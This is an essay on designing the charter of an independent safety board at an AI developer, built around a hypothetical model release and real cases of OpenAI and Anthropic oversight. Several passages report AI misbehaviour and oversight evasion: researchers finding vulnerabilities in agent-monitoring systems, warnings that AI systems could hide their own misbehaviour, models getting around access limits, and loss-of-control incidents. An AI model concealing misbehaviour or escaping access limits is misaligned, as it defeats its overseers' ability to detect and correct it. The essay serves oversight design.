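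Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described two more cases in a 2025 extract from her book about Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour meeting of the directors. One director learned of it on the way out, when an employee stopped them in the hallway.

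The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within a week. OpenAI has a different view of what went wrong. Its March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, replied to Toner in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable defence of the launch, since few people expected it to matter so much, but it does not address the missing approvals that Hagey later described.

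In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

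Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that the SSC now asks for more data when it wants it, but a committee can ask only about things it has some reason to suspect.

The employee in the hallway gave the directors the kind of information a staff line to the board is meant to provide, but only by chance. Larkfield could give all staff a direct way to contact Farrow, and her board could interview staff privately. If it chose ten people at random every quarter, being interviewed would not mark anyone as a complainer. Members would still have to check what they heard against documents, as Toner did when she asked for proof of the approvals, because a sincere employee may be repeating someone else's mistake.

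### The report is incomplete or too favourable

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate.

One problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. If a company asks twenty researchers whether a model could replace them, and nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank, reporting that all twenty said no hides the one person who may have been unsure. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

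METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had results from its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. A board that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the survey's weakness, and might have trusted a similar survey the next time, when the conclusion could be wrong.

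The public version also left out some of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research.

The next risk report, in August, raised a more serious concern. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded in November that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

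METR published a separate assessment the same day. It estimated that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate alone does not prove the August report wrong, because it describes the pace of improvement two months later. METR's comparison of the public report with the private material is better evidence.

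The choice of models also affects the reported figures. In its technical document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, which was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Larkfield sent Farrow figures for released models only, the figures could be accurate and still leave out the models she most needed to know about.

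With raw test results, a safety board could find a miscounted answer or an omitted model. It should also see both the internal and public versions of any report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR this access for the review by sharing both redacted and unredacted drafts.

Independent experiments can reveal things a company does not know. METR's *Updates* describes how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. Neither company could have included weaknesses it had not found in its reports to a board.

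Farrow cannot order Larkfield to run a new test, but her board could hire its own testers to work on a copy of Wren, as long as the release did not have to wait for their results. That right would help only if the board used it. In August, thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so.

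### The overseer cannot pass on what it saw

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess the pace of research at the company. It saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. It then gave Anthropic a full report of roughly 100 pages. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

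Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, as many did. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. This matters more because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same data, but nobody outside the two organisations could attempt one.

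Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

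McCandlish's argument has some merit, because a safety overseer should not publish instructions for faster AI development. But it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders most need, and Anthropic decided what to remove. McCandlish also said the work was separate from Anthropic's newer programme of embedded evaluators, whose terms allow only narrow redactions.

Companies had even more control in an earlier METR pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that a company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers could not tell whether a company had withdrawn because it disliked the findings. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR did not flag every redaction.

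Independent experiments can partly get around redactions. Anthropic's right to redact covered non-public information, and METR can test a released model without using any. For example, METR (2026) measured the length of software tasks that several released Claude models could complete. But such tests reveal little about the more capable models that a company is still using only internally.

An internal safety board has one advantage over METR here. Farrow can give Larkfield's directors the whole report because they already have a right to the company's secrets. She would need to remove sensitive details only from a public version. If the directors ignore her, she has the same problem as METR. thezvi proposes that Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would put the evidence before people who could act on it.

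### How much can five part-time members read?

One criticism of embedded evaluation is that six people cannot follow everything that happens in a large AI laboratory. Farrow's board has one-thirteenth as much time as they do. Its five members each work two eight-hour days a month, or 240 hours a quarter in total, while six people working 40 hours a week have 3,120 hours in a 13-week quarter.

Suppose each member spends half of that time in meetings and interviews. That leaves 24 hours a quarter for reading. At three minutes a page, a busy quarter might look like this:

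| Document | Pages | Hours per reader |
|---|---|---|
| A risk report as long as Anthropic's from August 2026 | 186 | 9.3 |
| An outside assessment as long as METR's full report | 100 | 5.0 |
| Safety reports on two new models, at 200 pages each | 400 | 20.0 |
| Thirty incident reports, at four pages each | 120 | 6.0 |
| Total | 806 | 40.3 |

The lengths of the model reports and incident reports are assumptions. On these figures, a member who tried to read everything would get through about 60 percent of it. If two members read each document instead, the average reading time falls to about 16 hours per person, which leaves eight hours for raw results. Having two readers also makes it more likely that someone will notice an appendix like the one in Wren's cyberattack report.

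Eight hours is too little time to review much raw data. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to look at them all. A company could send a board everything and still keep it from finding what matters. The board would need its own staff to search the records.

AI could help with the reading. But METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, so Farrow would be unwise to rely on Wren to summarise its own logs. Sending the logs to a competitor's model would expose Larkfield's secrets. Her staff could instead run an openly available model on the board's own computers and check a sample of its work by hand.

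### Inside information and trade secrets

Once a company's shares trade publicly, a safety report may be inside information. In early November 2026, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what KSL described as potentially the largest initial offering ever. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

US law forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. Information is important if a reasonable investor would probably want it when making a decision. For an uncertain event, the courts consider both its probability and its size. Suppose Farrow reads a test result that implies a 40 percent chance of a 30-day delay to Wren, which would cost Larkfield $150 million. The expected cost of $60 million could matter to investors if Larkfield earned $500 million a year, but would hardly matter if it earned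 $20 billion.

Farrow could break the law without trading herself. If she tipped off her brother about the result and he sold his shares, both could be liable. An SEC rule called Regulation FD also generally bars a listed company from giving important news to selected investors before the public, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. Larkfield would therefore need a written confidentiality agreement with every board member, especially any who owned shares.

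Trade secrets need similar protection. The law protects a secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it, so a developer that gave its training methods to five outsiders without restrictions could weaken its legal claim. The information also has to be secure. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a safety board's files would be a similar target.

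A safety board at a listed company therefore needs both a no-influence rule and an information barrier that keeps what its members learn from reaching investors, competitors, their other employers and their families. Larkfield could bar members from trading its shares and let them read documents only on secure computers. It could also put related companies on a watch list, as securities firms do, because a failed test might affect the share price of a supplier or a large customer.

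The barrier makes public protest harder. If Farrow resigned a week before Wren's release and explained why, she might disclose inside information. Even if she gave no reason, investors could guess that something was wrong.

Farrow can lawfully report some problems even if she has signed a confidentiality agreement. SEC rules forbid companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Federal trade secret law also protects someone who confidentially discloses a secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. But a release may be dangerous without being illegal. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, even if the company has broken no law. As a board member, Farrow may not count as an employee, so she could need the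 same protection in her contract.

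## How would the charter of such a board be written?

Most of Denise Farrow's rights, including her protection if she reports a danger, would have to come from a charter, the document that sets up Larkfield's safety board and defines its powers. Larkfield could make the board an internal committee or a separate organisation. Schuett and colleagues point out that an internal board can find out what is going on more easily, but managers can disband it. A company can bind itself by contract to an outside board, but information reaches that board more slowly, and few companies may want such a firm commitment.

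Larkfield should choose the outside form, a small nonprofit whose contract with the company contains the charter. Without a contract, Joan Petrie could withdraw most of the promises below whenever they became inconvenient.

### Mandate

A broad mandate such as "AI safety" lets the board follow a problem anywhere, but the reading could overwhelm five part-time members. A narrow mandate keeps the reading manageable, but managers can keep an awkward matter from the board by labelling it as something else, such as an IT fault.

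Schuett and colleagues warn that if an ethics board supports risk assessments, other teams may rely on its work and assess risks less thoroughly. Farrow's board would also be reviewing assessments it had helped to write, so the recommended clause leaves that job out:

> The board examines whether Larkfield finds, reduces and honestly reports serious dangers from its models, including models that it uses only internally. The board decides whether a matter falls under this clause. It does not make, approve, delay or veto operational decisions. A decision counts as operational from the day anyone starts preparing it.

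The last sentence stops members from lobbying for months before Petrie signs a release form.

### Appointment, pay, tenure and removal

If Petrie chose the members, she could fill the seats quickly, but she could also pick people unlikely to trouble her. Letting members choose their own successors would remove that influence, though nobody could then easily correct a board that had grown complacent. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee appoint the first members, because a bad start can end the project. Google closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it, partly because of protests over two of the members.

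Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that directors should ratify appointments to a company's internal safety bodies. OpenAI's leadership was appointing the Safety Advisory Group after only consulting the board.

A single non-renewable term removes one of the main reasons for members to keep quiet, the hope of reappointment. If five members serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so the company can't replace everyone at once, but the board loses its most experienced member every year. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) also recommends fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

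Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings. Under that system, whoever calls the meetings controls part of the fee. Larkfield should pay a flat $100,000 a year.

The removal clause needs more than a duty to give reasons, which did not protect the US inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025. Larkfield's clause therefore keeps a member in place during a dispute:

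> An outside committee nominates the first five members, who draw lots for terms of one to five years. The board nominates their successors, who each serve one five-year term. The directors may refuse one nominee for each vacancy if they give written reasons. Members own no Larkfield shares and do no other paid work for Larkfield during their term or for two years afterwards. Five of the seven directors may remove a member for serious misconduct, incapacity or a breach of this charter, but never for a question, finding or recommendation. A member who disputes the removal keeps the seat until an arbitrator rules.

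### Scheduled reports and incident alerts

The charter should avoid vague words like "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. A fixed list of what the board can see is easier to enforce, though it will miss dangers that nobody foresaw when writing it.

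A long list of events that trigger alerts can also give members too much to read. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro. At four pages each and three minutes a page, 80 incident reports would take a member 16 hours to read, two-thirds of the reading time available in a quarter. The charter should therefore limit alerts to the more serious events.

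| What Larkfield sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any failed safety test, and any dangerous result that has at least doubled since the last version tested | 24 hours |
| Any incident in which a model gets around a limit on its access, whichever department handles it | 24 hours |
| Every safety test report, with its appendices, raw results and the exact version tested | The day it is finished |
| A list of systems that no monitor covers | Every month |
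| The internal and public versions of each risk report | Seven days before publication |

The version tested matters because a model can change a lot in its last weeks of training. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats a warning, made before METR took its present name, that judging GPT-4's risks reliably would require experiments on the final version. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final launch candidates, so requiring tests of the final version is practical.

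### Access to staff and records

OpenAI lets Apollo Research speak freely only to employees whom the company has approved. A company can control leaks this way, but it also decides which doubts the assessor is likely to hear. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. These interviews take up engineers' time, and an employee may reveal a secret or pass on a misunderstanding.

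Employees also need protection from punishment. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to outsiders.

For records, IGnet's *IG Act of 1978* offers a useful rule: the head of a US agency may not stop the inspector general from starting or completing an audit. Larkfield's clause combines that rule with a short list of exceptions:

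> Any member may speak privately to any employee, and the employee need not tell a manager. Members have read-only access to all records about safety testing, monitoring and incidents, including staff messages in the channels used for that work. Larkfield may withhold customer data and legal advice, but must list what it withholds and why. Nobody at Larkfield may stop an inquiry or punish an employee for helping with one.

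### What members may say to management

A sanctions-style rule would let Farrow receive reports but forbid her to use them to influence a release, which would defeat the purpose of a safety board. If she learned that Wren could break into hospital networks, telling the directors would break the rule, because her only reason to tell them would be that they might act on it. Under General License H, the US government wanted American parent companies to stay out of their subsidiaries' Iranian deals, so their silence served its aim, but silence about a dangerous model protects nobody.

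Congress chose a narrower ban for inspectors general. In the 1970s a House committee wanted one official in the federal health and education department to identify serious problems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, the committee specified that the official have "no program operating responsibilities". That ban leaves inspectors general free to try to persuade an agency to change its position.

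Larkfield's charter should likewise forbid control and private pressure, and allow open persuasion.

| Kind of statement | Example | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did you test an older version of Wren? | Any employee |
| Finding | This test does not show that Wren is below the limit. | Petrie and the directors |
| Recommendation | Run 200 more attempts on the final version. | Petrie and the directors |
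| Instruction | Do not release Wren until you have run them. | Nobody |

Whether the board has made a recommendation or given an instruction depends on what the listener loses by refusing, not on the grammar of the sentence. "Have you thought about testing it again?" is an order if it comes from the person who sets your bonus. If the board can only record the refusal and report it in the usual way, it has made a recommendation. If it can respond by withholding an approval, postponing a date or affecting somebody's pay, it has given an instruction.

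A threat to publish is harder to classify. Suppose Farrow offers to leave a finding out of her annual report if Petrie runs another test. Petrie can refuse, but Farrow is still using the board's silence as a bargaining chip. The charter can prevent this by requiring the board to publish all its findings on a fixed schedule.

Under a standard licence condition published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, a nuclear site's safety committee may "consider or advise" only during a properly constituted meeting. This rule keeps a persuasive member from steering managers informally, but it is slow, so the condition provides a separate route for urgent safety proposals. Farrow's board can meet by phone at 12 hours' notice. Its quorum should be three, because Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction, and recusals will sometimes leave only four members.

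These points make up the permitted-contact rule, which replaces the stricter no-influence rule:

> Members may ask any employee about facts, reasons and plans, but may not tell employees what to do. No release or test has to wait for an answer to a member's question. Employees may correct the facts in a draft finding. Only the board, at a meeting, may issue final findings and recommendations, and it sends them in writing to the chief executive and every director at the same time. Members may not approve staff's work, comment on anyone's pay or promotion, or offer to change a report in return for action. The board logs every contact with Larkfield, leaving out the names of employees who speak in confidence, and an outside auditor reads the log each month.

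The board would still have some influence, because an engineer who receives a pointed question may change a test before anyone recommends it. The charter should allow this, since a board limited to questions that have no effect would learn very little. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the company's February 2026 risk report and used the answers as evidence in its review.

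### Authority over general reporting rules

The board could safely have authority over what Larkfield reports to it. Setting the form and deadline of future reports is not an operational decision, since it does not concern a particular case. This authority also prevents managers from redesigning a report after learning which page worries the board.

The board's authority must not extend to the tests themselves. If the board could require 5,000 attempts in every cyberattack test, it could delay any model by slowing its testing. It could also cause delay by changing a rule just before a release, so new rules should apply only to later models. Similarly, American parent companies could set general policy for their subsidiaries' trade with Iran but could not decide individual orders.

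> The board may set rules on what Larkfield reports to it, in what form and by when. The rules apply only to models that Larkfield has not begun to train. They may not require a test, set a pass mark or change a release date. The directors may cancel a rule if they publish their reasons.

### Escalation

If Farrow had to send her findings through Petrie, Petrie could soften or delay them, so the board should write to the directors itself.

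Whether the board should report to regulators is harder to decide. If it reports everything to the government, staff will soon tell it less, but if it reports nothing, only the directors can act. British nuclear sites must send the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a full record of each safety committee meeting within 14 days. If they intend to reject any of the committee's advice, they must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons. No US regulator has a comparable role for AI developers, so the charter can only name an authority to contact in extreme cases.

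Public statements reach people whom neither managers nor directors control, but a badly timed one could disclose inside information. An annual report reduces that risk. A good model for its contents is the current US Code, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, which requires inspectors general to list reports the agency did not comment on within 60 days, recommendations it has not carried out, and significant management decisions they disagree with.

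> The board must report any serious danger to the chief executive and every director within 48 hours of confirming it. If it believes Larkfield is breaking the law, or that a model could soon cause mass deaths, it must also tell the California attorney general. It publishes a statement 30 days after each major release and a full report every year, including every recommendation Larkfield rejected or did not answer.

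The word "must" gives members a duty that ordinary boardroom observers lack.

### Redaction and the right to dispute it

The charter could let the company approve every publication, remove only certain kinds of information, or remove nothing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that assessors needed its approval to publish pre-release findings, which is the strictest of these options. A ban on all redactions would be just as hard to defend, since a report might explain how to carry out the attack it describes.

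When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted version. It assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers learn more from such an assessment than from a black bar, but they still have to trust METR. Larkfield could add an independent referee, although that would mean giving its secrets to one more person:

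> Larkfield has ten days to redact trade secrets, security details, personal data and legal advice from a report before publication. It labels each redaction with the category that applies. The board may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction and explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. A referee chosen by both sides reads any disputed passage and rules within 14 days. Larkfield may not redact the directors' copy.

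### Staff and budget

Farrow needs analysts who work only for her. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was "often missing key details". Inspectors general have authority to hire their own staff (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

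A yearly grant from Larkfield would be the simplest way to fund the board, but also the easiest to cut after an unfavourable report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that could become financially dependent on the AI companies they assess. Meta paid several years of funding in advance into the trust that funds its Oversight Board, and Caputo suggests a separate fund that does not depend on the company's growth. But if Larkfield pays in advance, it can't easily recover the money from a board that does poor work.

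| Annual cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five members at $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Four analysts at $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Outside testers, lawyers, computing and the referee | $800,000 |
| Total | $2,500,000 |

Five years would cost $12.5 million, or what Wren is expected to earn in two and a half days.

> Larkfield pays five years of the board's budget into an independent trust when this charter takes effect and tops up the trust every year. Larkfield may not take money back. The board hires and dismisses its own staff, who may not work for Larkfield within two years of leaving.

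### Breach and remedy

Larkfield might send a report late. If the charter has no penalty for this, Farrow can only complain. If it lets her end the contract, doing so would also end her access, as resigning did for Axon's board members. A fine is better, but paying it to the board would give members a reason to look for trivial breaches, so the money should go elsewhere.

Concealment is harder to prove than lateness, because a manager who never mentioned something can say that nobody asked. Requiring signed answers to specific questions helps, since an answer can be shown to be false. METR did something similar in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, when it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming key assumptions.

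> Twice a year the chief executive signs a statement that Larkfield has sent the board everything this charter requires, or lists what is missing. For each day a report is late, Larkfield pays $100,000 to a charity with no ties to the board or the company. An arbitrator may order Larkfield to hand over records or restore access, but may not order it to release or withhold a model. If a member breaks the permitted-contact rule, the auditor tells the directors and the board.

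Larkfield should also put its reporting duties in its published safety framework, so that California can penalise a breach.

### Wren's last two weeks

The charter is in force when Wren's cyberattack report arrives, 14 days before release. In Larkfield's safety test, a model tries to break into a simulated hospital network and fails the test if it gets in on 25 percent or more of its attempts. The older version of Wren got in on 2 of 40 attempts, or 5 percent.

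| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Farrow and one of the machine-learning researchers read the report. Ilse Brandt, who used to run the testing team, stays out. Farrow asks the head of testing why the team used an older version. |
| 2 | The head of testing replies that the final version was not ready. She decides to run 40 attempts on it overnight. |
| 3 | The final version gets in nine times, or 22.5 percent. It passes, but the rate has more than doubled, so Larkfield alerts the board. |
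| 4 | The four eligible members meet by phone and draft a finding. The testers check the facts. |
| 5 | The board writes to Petrie and all seven directors. It finds that the test does not show Wren to be below the limit, and recommends 200 more attempts, which would take six days. |
| 6–14 | Petrie does nothing, because Wren passed. The directors' next meeting is on day 20. |
| 15 | Larkfield releases Wren. |
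| 45 | The board publishes its finding and the recommendation that Larkfield did not follow. |

The board's finding is sound. A model that got in at a true rate of exactly 25 percent would have about a 44 percent chance of scoring nine or fewer out of 40, and so passing. Nine successes are consistent with a true rate from about 12 to 38 percent. Suppose that the larger test would have recorded 64 successes in 200 attempts, or 32 percent, which is a clear failure, but that nobody at Larkfield knows this on day 15.

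Under this charter, Farrow's question led to an unplanned test, and seven people with the power to stop the release had ten days' written notice. If the charter had banned all influence, she might not have dared to ask the question and could not have sent the memo. But a report-only board depends on its readers to act. If the directors had called a special meeting on day 6, they could have ordered the larger test and had the result on day 12.

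### Three variants of the charter

Suppose first that Petrie must answer each recommendation in writing within five days, and Larkfield can't release the model until she has. Her answer is due on day 10. To write it, she has to ask the head of testing whether nine out of 40 is good enough, and she may not like the reply. If she orders the larger test on day 6, it ends on day 11 and Wren fails under Larkfield's own rules. But she could truthfully write that Wren met the limit the company had set in advance, and release it on time. The directors would then have her reasons on file.

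This board is still report-only, even though the release requires a written answer from Petrie, because she can write that paragraph whenever she likes. If the board could reject her answer as inadequate, it could hold up the release. A board stops being report-only when the company has to wait for something that only the board can give.

The second variant crosses that line by letting three members postpone a release once, by seven days. They vote to do so on day 5, which moves the release to day 22 and costs Larkfield $35 million at $5 million a day. The board still can't order the larger test, but the test now fits easily into the extra week, and Petrie would struggle to explain leaving it out. If the members think the model has an even chance of failing the larger test, the delay is worth the cost when stopping a failing model would prevent more than $70 million of harm on average.

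The same power could change what happens on day 2, because the head of testing now knows that a bad overnight result could cost the company $35 million. If she skips the 40 attempts, the board has only the old result and the appendix, and must decide on much weaker evidence whether to use its one delay.

In the third variant, the board has a veto, so Larkfield can't release Wren without its consent. On day 5 the board withholds consent until the testers have run 200 attempts. Petrie orders the attempts, Wren fails on day 11, and the release stops. The veto works best on this danger, but the board must also judge all the others. Members who could read only about 60 percent of a busy quarter's documents would be consenting to the release of the whole model, and would share the blame if a biology report nobody had opened described the danger. Petrie would also have far more reason to care who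 sat on the board.

Schuett and colleagues mention a compromise in which the directors can override an ethics board by reaching the same voting majority. If three of Farrow's four eligible members refused consent, six of the seven directors would have to vote to release Wren.

| Charter | Larger test before release? | Earliest release | Report-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Only if Petrie or the directors want it | Day 15 | Yes |
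| Written answer | More likely, but Petrie can refuse | Day 15 | Yes, if the board cannot reject the answer |
| Seven-day delay | Very likely, if the testers still produce the warning | Day 22 | No |
| Veto | Yes, if the testers still produce the warning | Day 15 if Wren passes; otherwise when the board consents | No |

### Should the board's decisions bind the company?

Schuett and colleagues think that boards with legally binding decisions are likely to be more effective and would be a more credible commitment to safety. They also expect many companies to refuse to give a board this power, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. Even a binding contract can't physically stop a release. If Petrie released Wren despite a veto, Larkfield would owe damages for breaking the contract, but a company earning $5 million a day might decide to pay them, so the veto needs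 to be backed by a large penalty or a court order.

Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, make the strongest case for binding power. They argue that real independence includes the power to bind the company, and they point to more than 200 decisions in which Meta was bound to restore or remove posts. They also want the company to reply publicly to any advice it is free to reject. Wren's nine successes out of 40 fit their argument well, since Petrie could ignore a correct warning without immediate consequences.

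Their own board is a weaker precedent than it seems, however, because its binding rulings cover only individual posts, which seldom affect Meta's income much. A veto over Wren would bind Larkfield on its most expensive decision of the year. They also want standards that a company can't change for day-to-day convenience, which would have helped Larkfield more directly. If Larkfield's framework had required 200 attempts on the final version, Wren would have failed without a veto.

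Other critics doubt that an overseer chosen by the company helps at all. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors examine, which a truly independent investigation would not allow. AI Frontiers objects to auditors whom developers choose and pay. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

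At Larkfield, false assurance could arise without anyone lying. On day 15 the company could announce that its independent safety board had reviewed Wren. Customers would probably take that as approval, and the board's own account would not appear for another 30 days. A hospital that bought Wren in the meantime might take fewer precautions than if no board existed.

The charter can reduce this danger by letting Larkfield mention the board's review only in wording the board has agreed to. The board should also be free to give no opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models examined and records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". For Wren, the agreed wording could be that the board recommended a larger cyberattack test and Larkfield did not run it. Petrie would probably prefer to say nothing, which would at least mislead nobody. These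 rules only partly answer the objection, because Larkfield wrote the charter and could refuse to renew it.

The case for a board that advises but has no decision power rests on candour and clear responsibility. In the worked release, the decisive evidence came from an extra test that a tester ran because somebody asked a question. If she would have done the same for a board with a veto, the case is much weaker. Nobody has tested inside an AI developer whether staff would be as helpful to a board with a veto, but Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee meets no pushback, which suggests that staff may cooperate with a powerful overseer too.

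British nuclear sites show that a hazardous industry can use committees that only advise, but ONR receives their minutes and hears about rejected advice. Caputo, who wants safety teams inside AI companies to have more independence, likewise gives the power to override the chief executive to the directors above them, and thinks external regulation would still be necessary. He also concedes that independent teams bring friction and use resources that could go to other work. On day 5, Larkfield's directors had the power and the warning, but no duty to meet. One more sentence in the charter would have given them that duty without giving Farrow's board any power over the release:

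> If the board reports a serious danger in a model that is due for release, the directors must meet before the release and record their decision and reasons.
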